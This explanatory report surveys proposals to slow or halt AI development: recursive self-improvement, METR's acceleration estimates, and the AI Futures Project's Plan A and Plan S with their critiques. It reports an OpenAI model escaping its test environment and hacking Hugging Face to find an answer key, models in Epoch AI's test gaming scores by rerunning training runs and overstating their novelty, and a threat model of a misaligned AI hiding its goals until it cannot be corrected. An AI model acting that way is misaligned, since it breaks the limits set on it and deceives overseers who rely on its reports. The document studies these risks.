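# Slowing AI development below its maximum speed: proposals, measures and growth forecasts

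## What maximum speed, slowing and halting mean

Slowing AI development means letting AI systems become more capable each year, but more slowly than their developers could achieve. Halting it means developers stop creating more capable systems, whether or not people keep using existing ones. Both ideas respond to the worry that progress could speed itself up as AI systems, which already do part of the research that produces the next AI systems, do more of it. People in the field call this process recursive self-improvement, or RSI. An intelligence explosion is a period when this happens, with each generation of AI speeding up the making of the next.

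Some people who work on AI want that process to run slower than it could. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its work so that safety measures can catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group of the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has proposed a decade-long slowdown called Plan A and has described an outright ban on more capable AI, called Plan S, as an alternative. Comparing such proposals requires knowing what they would slow and what speed they are measured against.

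### The feedback loop

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into inputs, a process and outputs. The inputs are data, human labour, compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI systems) and, increasingly, coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision). In the process, researchers think of an idea, design a test for it, build the software to run the test at scale, look for bugs, and use whatever works to train the next model. The output is a more capable model.

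The loop closes when developers use that model as a better coding agent to start the next round. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this loop at Anthropic. The company hands coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model takes on more of the work, so its successor arrives sooner still. With each round, people also have less time to check a new model before it helps build the next one, which is the main reason anyone wants to slow the loop down.

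A loop of this kind can speed up or slow down. Suppose that AI's research ability first doubles in 12 months. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the intervals are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on. They never add up to more than 24 months, so on paper ability grows without limit within two years. If each doubling instead takes a quarter longer than the last, ability keeps doubling, but at longer and longer intervals. AI helps with the research in both cases, but progress speeds up only if AI researchers improve faster than the next discovery gets harder to find.

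Two practical limits also slow the loop. OpenAI acknowledges both in an account of its research, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) summarises. One is that some work is hard to automate. As agents take over the rest, the remaining tasks take up more of the researchers' time and begin to limit the overall speed. If AI cut the time for 80% of a project to zero while people did the other 20% at their old speed, the project would run five times as fast, and no further improvement in the automated part would help.

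Compute is the other limit. An agent may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still occupies chips for as long as the training run takes, and a thousand agents have to share the same chips. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The researchers value the agents very highly, but they would give up a larger share of their team's staff than of its compute, which gives some sense of how scarce chips are.

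### Maximum speed as a counterfactual

Maximum speed is the fastest pace of capability progress that the available compute, people and AI systems would allow if nobody held back. Kokotajlo measures delay against this pace. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he expects developers to need several stops on the way to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks), including some to restart training runs. He thinks these stops would add up to "more than just a few months delayed from maximum speed". He also doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence with the values its makers intend at maximum speed, much as nobody can build a safe car while spending nothing on seat belts.

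Nobody can observe this speed directly, because it is how fast AI would develop if nobody held back, and developers sometimes do. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement-learning work (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring. The company can only guess how capable its models would be now without the pause.

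The answer also depends on which resources count as available. AI companies use part of their compute for research and part to serve paying customers. A company that moved all its chips to research would progress faster for a while, but would lose the revenue that pays for next year's chips. Analysts might disagree about whether maximum speed includes that option. An estimate of how many months a policy delays AI is therefore only as accurate as its model of what would have happened without the policy.

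Under this definition, developers are slowing if they move less quickly than they could, even if they move faster than they did last year. A company that could have tripled its pace but only doubled it would be slowing. A company could also lose pace without holding back, for example because its chips arrived late. Anthropic's progress sped up sharply in the same year that its chief executive called for the industry to slow down, but the speed-up alone does not show whether the company was holding back.

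### Four things a policy can restrict

"Slowing AI" can mean limiting any of four quantities. A government could cap the highest capability level that any developer may reach, for example by forbidding systems that outperform top human experts. It could limit the rate at which capability rises, so that systems improve every year without an intelligence explosion. It could limit the stock of compute by rationing chips. Or it could limit deployment by restricting how many copies of existing systems run, for how many users and in which jobs.

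The amount of AI, measured by compute and deployment, can grow quickly while the capability of the best system stays the same. If regulators froze capability at today's level, chip factories would keep working and businesses would keep finding uses for the existing models. If the stock of chips doubled every year, the same model could run in 32 times as many copies after five years. Kokotajlo expects that even with AI frozen at its mid-2026 level, the world would go through a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years. A halt to capability progress is therefore compatible with very fast economic change, and Plan A relies on this.

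Restricting compute does not hold progress to a set rate, because developers who could buy no more chips would still look for better ways to train models on the chips they have. There is recent evidence that progress can speed up for reasons other than hardware. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

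The four quantities affect one another over time. For example, halting capability alone can raise the maximum speed of later development. If developers stop at the brink of an intelligence explosion and the world keeps building data centres, the stock of compute might be ten or even a hundred times larger by the time anyone resumes. Kokotajlo warns that progress would then be even faster than without the pause.

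Doubling times make it easier to compare growth in chips, copies or economic output. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year is (1 + g)^T times as large after T years. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 1.3 times the start |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
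| 85% | 13.5 months | 470 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

An annual growth rate of 3% is close to the modern average for the world economy, and 30% is a common threshold for what economists call explosive growth. An economy growing at 100% a year doubles only six weeks sooner than one of the same initial size growing at 85%, but after ten years it is more than twice as large.

The formula does not apply to benchmark scores. Capability has no natural unit, and researchers usually track its growth by how many points the best models gain on an index each year. "Twice as fast" on such an index means that the best models gain twice as many points a year, not that they are twice as capable or that their ability doubles in half the time.

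### Milestones and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project defines levels of AI capability by the human work that AI could take over. An Automated Coder could replace the entire coding staff of an AI project. A Superhuman AI Researcher could also replace the researchers, because it matches the best of them in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligence, an AI must exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

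The group's forecasting tool, the AI Futures Model, turns compute and research labour into progress in a repeating cycle:

- People and AI coders build and run experiments. Their labour, the compute available for experiments and their research taste together determine how much research gets done.
- Research raises software efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets out of a given quantity of chips. Each further gain takes more research than the last, because ideas become harder to find.
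- Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives "effective compute", the model's measure of how far AI has come.
- More effective compute means better AI coders with better taste, and these supply labour for the next round.

To estimate dates for the cycle, the forecasters start from the trend METR has measured in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time a person would need. They extend the trend and guess what task length would amount to full automation of coding. They then adjust for limits on chips, investment and energy, which would slow the trend, and for AI's own help with research, which would speed it up.

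Once AI has replaced the human researchers, the outcome in the model depends mostly on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In simulations where it does, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, and superintelligence can follow within months. In other simulations, the acceleration fades and further progress requires more chips. The forecasters took some of the model's numbers from data and chose the rest by intuition. They left out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy, which could speed up progress, and shortages of training data, which could slow it down.

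The forecast dates have moved a good deal. When the group released the model at the end of 2025, Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, put the median for an Automated Coder in mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research, a harder milestone, was the end of 2028. These are two people's views, so the gap overstates how far either one has moved. Kokotajlo points to METR's task-length trend, which appears to be steepening, though AI has nearly exhausted the benchmark behind it and the shape of the curve is hard to make out. He also points to AI companies' revenue, which at recent growth rates would reach the scale of a largely automated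 economy within a decade.

### The pace in late 2026

The most detailed study of the loop in operation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's central estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

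Much of the public case that AI development is accelerating rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding that the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's part in the research. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic without its AI would be improving its models at about 1.2 times its old pace.

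The number may be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. It could soon be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees thought the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, since faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

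Anthropic's early-warning threshold for an intelligence explosion is two years of progress in one year, at which point it plans to have much stronger security and monitoring in place. A rate of 1.9 times is almost at that threshold. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

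An explosion requires the pace to keep rising, but a single doubling could have a cause that does not repeat. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested several curves against four measures of capability and found an earlier speed-up in three of them, apparently due to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The curve that predicted those three measures best was a slower straight line followed by a faster one, rather than a line that steepens continuously. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI assistance played a large role in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. The present case is more worrying because AI assistance now seems to be the main cause, and that assistance gets better with every model.

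A test by the research group Epoch AI shows how much of the loop still depends on people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. Each model had to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. The group compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% without correcting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

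The models also misreported their work. Both reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their results. Both also made their methods sound newer than they were. A laboratory that relied on such researchers would lose much of the time saved, because people would have to check everything. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, still fell short of its result, so they had difficulty carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from early evidence in two case studies. It argues that agents, which now make progress on many research benchmarks where success is easy to verify, cannot yet handle research without such clear-cut tasks.

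Epoch AI's result is consistent with METR's estimate. METR measured how fast a company moves when people direct the research and AI does more and more of the work, while Epoch AI measured what AI achieves when no person directs it. OpenAI's records show both conditions at one company. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. In October they succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 35% of the work of launching them. An intelligence explosion of the kind the AI Futures Model describes needs AI that can do the whole job, so Epoch AI's result is evidence against one having begun. It is weaker evidence about 2027, because it concerns one invention and two models that their makers have since replaced. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those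 of a year earlier would have.

The remaining disagreement is about how strong the loop will become. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates from current data that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects faster progress than in nearly any other technology, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. If Naam is right, maximum speed over the next few years is fast but fairly steady, and a slowdown would give up relatively little progress. If Kokotajlo's dates are right, maximum speed would rise steeply before the end of the decade, so the same rules would hold back much more.

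## AI 2040's Plan A, a slowdown that lasts a decade

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The story runs year by year, and more than a dozen supplements explain how each part might work. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction" in its *AI 2040* announcement. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the advice as "slow everything down". Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, warns that people will misread so short a summary. The Axios summary leaves out that, while Plan A slows the growth of capability, companies keep building data centres and people use more AI every year.

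Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the group recommends a few central policies and that nearly everything else in the scenario is its forecast of what would follow if governments adopted them. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that in the story, America makes only good choices, while other countries pursue their own interests and obstruct America when that benefits them. The year 2040 is also partly a storytelling choice. Alexander thinks that if it took until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should wait until then.

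The president in the story has other options. Plan D is to keep racing. Plan C is to slow down by the few months that the American lead over China allows, and Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI to protect that lead. Plan S is the ban on more capable AI. Of the plans that let AI keep advancing, only Plan A includes an agreement with China. The group thinks the US would not slow down by more than a few months without such an agreement.

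### The path from 2027 to 2040

In the story, the AI systems of 2027 and 2028 look much like those of 2026. They do more on their own, but people still manage them and they have not taken over coding. AI is the main topic of the 2028 election, and in 2029 the new president makes the deal with China. Without it, developers would have reached superintelligence in 2030. With it, capability follows a slower path:

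| Period | The most capable AI under Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | No progress for about six months, while the countries set up verification |
| Early 2030s | Cautious progress below a capability ceiling, which both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Top-expert-dominating AI, then a complete halt at that level |
| 2040 | Superintelligence |

Plan A is a slowdown with two halts. The halt in 2029 is short and practical. The second, at expert level, lasts for years (Kokotajlo at one point places it in the late 2030s) and ends when researchers have solved alignment, the problem of giving AI the values its makers intend. If they never solve it, the plan allows the halt to continue indefinitely. Meanwhile, the number of chips, copies and robots keeps rising, so the group expects the economy to grow by about 85% a year even though the best AI gets no smarter. Around 2040, governments give AI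 systems they trust the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to decide ordinary policy. Soon afterwards, those AI systems begin the intelligence explosion that the deal had prevented.

AI improves slowly in the early 2030s, mostly through hardware. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, describes Plan A as holding software back from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. Companies may still research new algorithms, but they must publish them, and a consortium of the participating countries decides which ones are too dangerous to use.

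Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028, which implies about an even chance that a deal made in 2029 would come too late. Partly for this reason, he now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and approach China afterwards.

### Four principles

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the deal rests on four principles. The first is to gain time: governments forbid companies to let AI run AI research as fast as it can, so that progress continues at roughly the pace of the last couple of decades.

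The second principle is total research transparency, which requires countries to separate two kinds of data centre. Inference centres serve customers, whose conversations stay private. Training centres produce new models, and anyone, including rival companies, academics and foreign governments, can read their logs as they appear. The logs cover the models' architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could misbehave between visits or pass off dangerous training as harmless safety research. Some of his co-authors thought more ordinary auditing would probably be enough. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this principle the main way countries would decide what to regulate, since they can argue only about research they can see.

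Publishing research can both slow and speed up AI development. A company that must share a new method at once gains little from finding it first, so it has less reason to race. But weaker developers advance faster when they can copy the leaders. The group welcomes this, because its third principle is to spread AI widely. If several companies in several countries reach the same level, no single firm or government controls the only large workforce of expert AIs. Kokotajlo argues that being six months behind the leader is only a modest disadvantage at an ordinary pace of progress, but could become an enormous gap in capability during an intelligence explosion.

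The fourth principle is to make progress reversible. If the deal collapses, countries should fall back to roughly the compute they had before it, so that a new race would be no faster than the old one.

All of this requires each government to know where the other's chips are. Alexander thinks new chips are easy to control, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors would find existing chips by checking sales records and looking for data centres that use a power plant's worth of electricity. He reports the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of the total. Monitoring equipment for the data centres might take one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours puts its initial cost at a few billion dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. Until the equipment was ready, inspectors could confirm that the chips were off,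 which would be expensive because the chips would serve no customers.

A government could hide the remaining 1.5%. In a side story, the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret project beneath a hydroelectric power station. The group calculates that a project of this size would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. A commenter who defends the plan on the LessWrong copy of Zvi's survey estimates that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should also expect the largest companies, with far more chips, to get there within months if unrestrained. That is a good reason for anyone who fears secret projects to fear the present race even more. But it doesn't make the projects easier to find, and they become more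 dangerous as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given level of AI.

### Why a decade

Many people in the field think that a few extra months for safety would be enough. Kokotajlo disagrees, mainly because some failures can stay hidden. A capable AI with the wrong goals might realise that its developers would correct it, and so behave well until they no longer could. OpenAI could strengthen its security after its model hacked Hugging Face because the failure was obvious, but developers don't know to fix a failure they can't see.

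The stops and restarts that Kokotajlo expects would also take time, since each of several changes of approach would involve several training runs. Some safety measures would add to the delay by making AI less efficient, so developers would need more compute or more time. Current models reason in words that people can read, called a chain of thought. Developers might replace this with neuralese, a design that passes internal states directly from one step to the next. In Kokotajlo's hypothetical example, neuralese is five times as efficient but makes a model's plans much harder to read. A developer that kept the readable design would then need five times the compute for the same result, or would have to wait. Improving training data takes time too. Some of the coding exercises that companies use are impossible to solve honestly, so they reward models for cheating. Companies look for such exercises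 and remove them, but this is not their highest priority while they are racing one another.

Kokotajlo is not sure that a decade would be enough either, and thinks it probably would not be if people did all the research themselves. Plan A therefore halts at the level of top human experts, where the group expects AI to be capable enough to do alignment research but still weak enough for people to control. AI systems from other companies would monitor everything it did, and further systems would try to beat the monitors to expose their weaknesses. According to Astral Codex Ten, the data centres' outgoing connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

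With the AI contained, researchers would retrain and redesign it until it was honest in every situation they could test. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion such AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could then work out within a few years how to align a superintelligence. That step is a guess, and nobody knows whether a solution exists. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose comments Zvi collects, expects people who work with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers and go ahead anyway. But he thinks trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades governments to adopt a ban.

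Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer than a decade or two. Agreements decay. The START and New START treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades before lapsing in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A longer slowdown would also give a secret project more time to succeed. And training a dangerous AI would eventually take so few chips that inspectors could not hope to find them all. The length of Plan A is a compromise between two guesses, how long alignment will take and how long the deal can last. If alignment takes longer than the deal lasts, the plan's allowance for an indefinite halt will not help, because the deal will already have ended.

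### The compute that piles up

The main objection to the plan concerns the chips that countries would build while it lasted. Kokotajlo himself warns that they would make any later race faster, and Davidson puts numbers on the problem. By the group's own figures, the world's stock of AI compute grows about fivefold each year from 2030 to 2033, and more slowly after that. It is roughly 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. The group also estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute has grown by a factor C, the explosion speeds up by a factor S:

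S = 5^(log₁₀ C) ≈ C^0.7

This gives 5 × 5 = 25 for 2033 and 5 to the fourth power, or about 600, for 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

Davidson adds that a country that broke the deal could immediately use all the algorithms that companies had published and the consortium had banned. By then, more companies and countries would be able to start an explosion, and each might go first for fear that another would.

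The figure for 2040 is hard to take literally, because the calculation applies the fivefold rule, itself an estimate, four times in a row. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's post also objects that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If a researcher has to wait a week for an experiment's result, more chips do not shorten the wait. If such waits made up a tenth of the original year, the explosion would take at least about five weeks, however much compute was available. Even five weeks would leave governments little time to notice a violation, agree on what it meant and respond.

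How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can hardly make things worse. If a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the stockpile could create a new danger.

How much people know about alignment when an explosion begins may matter more than its speed, and they should have learned a lot during several years under the deal. The people and AI systems in charge could also choose to go more slowly than their chips allowed. Kokotajlo makes part of this case, arguing that the science done in the meantime would leave the world better prepared even if the deal collapsed. The argument is strongest if the slowdown ends because researchers feel ready. If it ends because governments no longer trust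 each other, they will be in a hurry and may not stop to apply what the researchers have learned.

### Destroying the new chips

The group proposes that countries destroy the stockpile if the deal fails, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The plan includes two methods, in case one does not work. New chips would run only as long as they kept receiving a code from the rival country. Countries would also build their new data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. A rival could then seize or destroy them without firing missiles at the other's home territory and risking a world war.

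Davidson doubts that this would work. If an explosion can finish within days, inspectors have to detect it and armies have to destroy the chips before it does. A government that planned to cheat might disable the chips' shutdown mechanism beforehand and send troops to defend its data centres. It might also copy its best models and methods elsewhere before anyone attacked.

His greatest concern is that governments would not want to destroy the chips. In nuclear deterrence, the fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking first. Here, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. To stop the cheat from rebuilding quickly, it would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, and expect to lose its own. By then these would make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hold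 back. In the scenario's 2040, it has more than half as much compute as the US, but it would have only about a tenth as much if both countries destroyed everything new and fell back on the older chips kept in storage.

Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and says it should be, so that nobody destroys data centres over a tariff. He thinks countries would accept that cost to stop something terrifying and would bargain over anything less. He concedes that there is an awkward case in between, in which a new American president lets companies build superintelligence because of real but incomplete progress in alignment. Other countries would have doubts but might not be frightened enough to wreck their own economies, so America would go ahead and they would hope it went well. Kokotajlo still considers this safer than the present race, because years of slower progress and public scrutiny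 would have come first. But the extra chips would still be running, so the plan would not have made progress reversible in this case.

Davidson leans towards the opposite arrangement, in which countries stop building data centres and chip factories and let algorithms improve slowly. If that deal broke down, nobody would have a stockpile of chips, and building one would take time. Governments could also change course more easily. They could allow more chips later if new algorithms proved hard to make safe, whereas a government that started with chips would have to persuade its citizens to give them up.

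Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this is a "very reasonable alternative plan", but he preferred his own for several reasons. One is that an algorithm can't be uninvented. He also suspects that new designs cause more alignment problems than larger models, or more copies, of a familiar design. Finally, a growing supply of chips makes it easier to use safer designs. If a readable design needs ten times the compute, the world could have enough chips for it after a year or two of building. Davidson accepts that readable designs are a large advantage and that new algorithms would be more likely than new chips to end up in secret projects.

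Under either version, countries acquire something that is hard to give up. Methods cannot be forgotten, whereas the chips in the group's version could be destroyed, though nobody would want to do it. Because chips are also large and visible, the group's version is safer if governments really would destroy them, but Davidson doubts that step most.

Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China, which would nearly catch up with the US in compute and could read every published algorithm. If the deal then failed, China would have a better chance of winning the race than it has now. He still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination, and he is sympathetic to it overall.

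### Objections to the deal itself

Some critics reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whose response Zvi quotes, finds the scenario very implausible because he does not believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Zvi expects superintelligence soon, but agrees that people who do not should oppose anything like Plan A.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped to critique drafts of the scenario, calls it an optimistic forecast. According to Zvi, Ngo objects that readers cannot tell which events the group wants and which it included to be realistic. Ngo would have preferred a slower handover of power to AI and no dates, since many people will remember only "2040". Zvi replies that such a story needs dates, and that critics would have mocked the group for leaving them out. He adds that the group would also like a slower handover.

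This optimism matters most in the consortium's decisions about which research to allow. In the story, its members repeatedly choose wisely. Kokotajlo, however, thinks the plan is most likely to fail through such a decision, with regulators approving an AI that they wrongly believe to be safe, probably in the first few years, when they have the least experience.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks how the consortium would reach decisions. It quotes an episode from 2031 in which a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators are alarmed because safety tests take place before release, and a model that kept learning afterwards could acquire abilities that nobody had tested. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban on condition that the US adopts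 one too.

The post objects that Plan A has detailed rules for monitoring and destroying chips, but few for settling disagreements before they reach that point. International agreements normally include a procedure for settling disputes, so that the stronger side does not simply get its way. Under Plan A's terms, governments would hesitate to give a rival so much power over their economies. They might also worry that a rival whose economy depended less on chips would trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but governments might have to rely on experts who disagree with one another to tell whether an intelligence explosion is under way.

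One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The author argued that even without one, transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation. That may be true once a deal is in force, but the critic mainly argues that the lack of a procedure would keep governments from signing one.

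China's reasons for joining are uncertain too. In the scenario, it agrees largely because it is losing. The post puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots, so its leaders may not think they are losing. Kokotajlo also believes they currently expect their position to improve with time. The group replied that if China caught up, the US would have more reason to want a deal. But both countries must want a deal at the same time, and whichever is ahead will have little reason to sign unless it fears AI itself.

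Another objection is that the plan threatens privacy, because nearly all AI use would run through data centres that governments can inspect, at a time when most business and politics would depend on AI. According to the post, only 100,000 H100-equivalents of compute worldwide would come with a guarantee that nobody stores customers' conversations, while up to 100 billion could run without one. The reply offered to make the private share much larger and to drop the plan's ban on more advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those changes would remove much of the objection on paper, but the deal has no mechanism to stop a government from ignoring the privacy rules.

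### Tabletop exercises and the authors' odds

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. Most begin a few months before AI takes over AI research and cover about a year in six or seven turns. The exercises usually end with superintelligent AI that could easily take control if it were misaligned. Leaders quite often agree to shut everything down, but tend to do so only after something drastic, such as an AI escaping from its data centre, and by then it is usually too late.

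In about ten exercises, the players assumed at the start that the US and China wanted something like Plan A and had informally agreed to it. They still had to work out the details and could change their minds. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these games went much better on average, though a few ended badly. In roughly two of them, the players restricted the compute for AI development but did not require companies to publish their research. The limits were so strict that few people could work with the AI systems, and alignment research made little progress. After a couple of years, a new administration lifted the limits, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. In another game, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi.

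The exercises cannot show whether governments would accept Plan A, because the players began with an agreement already in place. There were also only ten games, and in this kind of exercise whoever plays the AI systems may decide whether they are aligned. The failed games are more useful, since they suggest that limits on compute do little good unless researchers can use the extra time. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the plan's authors, argues in a comment quoted by Zvi that even an incomplete version would help, because verification and very strong transparency would achieve a good deal by themselves. The failed games are consistent with this, as the players had left transparency out. However, Kokotajlo thinks total research transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

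AI 2040 puts the chance that governments carry out Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. That range may be out of date, because Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. He sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do adopt it. Together, these figures give a 4% to 17% chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo still recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the present race continues.

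## Plan S and other proposals to halt development

Plan A would stop AI at the level of top human experts. Some people think that is too far and want governments to stop the creation of more capable AI much sooner. The AI Futures Project calls such a halt Plan S. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has proposed its own halt and drafted an international agreement to go with it. Others, such as Amodei, want slower development but reject a pause.

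### What Plan S would stop

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that there are several versions of Plan S, whose name Zvi glosses as "Shut It All Down". In the version his group uses, people keep the AI systems they already have, and companies may build more data centres to run them, but nobody may create new systems. All major countries ban research into more capable AI. AI 2040 imagines that computer scientists come to see such research as biologists see human cloning, so nobody with good job prospects wants to do it.

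Even then, the group expects AI to keep improving, though at most a tenth as fast as before. In the story, developers would have reached superintelligence in 2030, about a year after the deal, if nobody had stopped them. At a tenth of the speed, that year of progress would take ten years, so a ban in 2029 would delay superintelligence until about 2040, much as Plan A does. The real delay would probably be longer, because the ban would also prevent AI from speeding up the research, as it would have done in that last year.

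The tenfold figure is a guess about how well the taboo would work. One reviewer of the scenario thinks a slowdown of that size would require intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance, because the line between legitimate and forbidden research would be much vaguer than it is for cloning. Governments would then have a fairly short window to act, after AI became good enough to enforce a ban but before a ban would be too late to help.

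The group intends Plan S to be temporary. *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the scenario, quotes the group's view that in the best versions, countries stop making frontier AI more capable, then start again after several years of thinking and planning. Lifland, one of the plan's authors, has in mind a halt of at least three to five years, followed by a slower climb to superintelligence than in Plan A. Plan A also begins with a halt, of about six months, so the two plans are more similar than their names suggest. A government could also create a temporary halt by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers.

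Plan S shares a weakness with Plan A. It lets companies keep building data centres, so the longer it lasts, the more chips are available to anyone who breaks it. Readers of AI 2040 suggested a stricter variant in which the US, China and their allies would destroy many of the existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the lithography machines that print their circuits. They would also split up the engineering teams so that the know-how disappeared. In a gentler version, governments would end production of new lithography machines, retire the remaining ones over several years and let the stock of chips shrink.

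Either version would be very expensive but would make inspection easier, because inspectors can see whether someone is rebuilding a chip factory, whereas a forbidden algorithm fits on a memory stick. One of the scenario's authors replied that this variant might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world with billions of them, could give its owner a real advantage in a world that had given up its chips. In the author's example, countries are still arguing in 2040 about how to restart AI, while a hidden project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and is a few years from automating AI research.

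### MIRI's Off Switch and draft agreement

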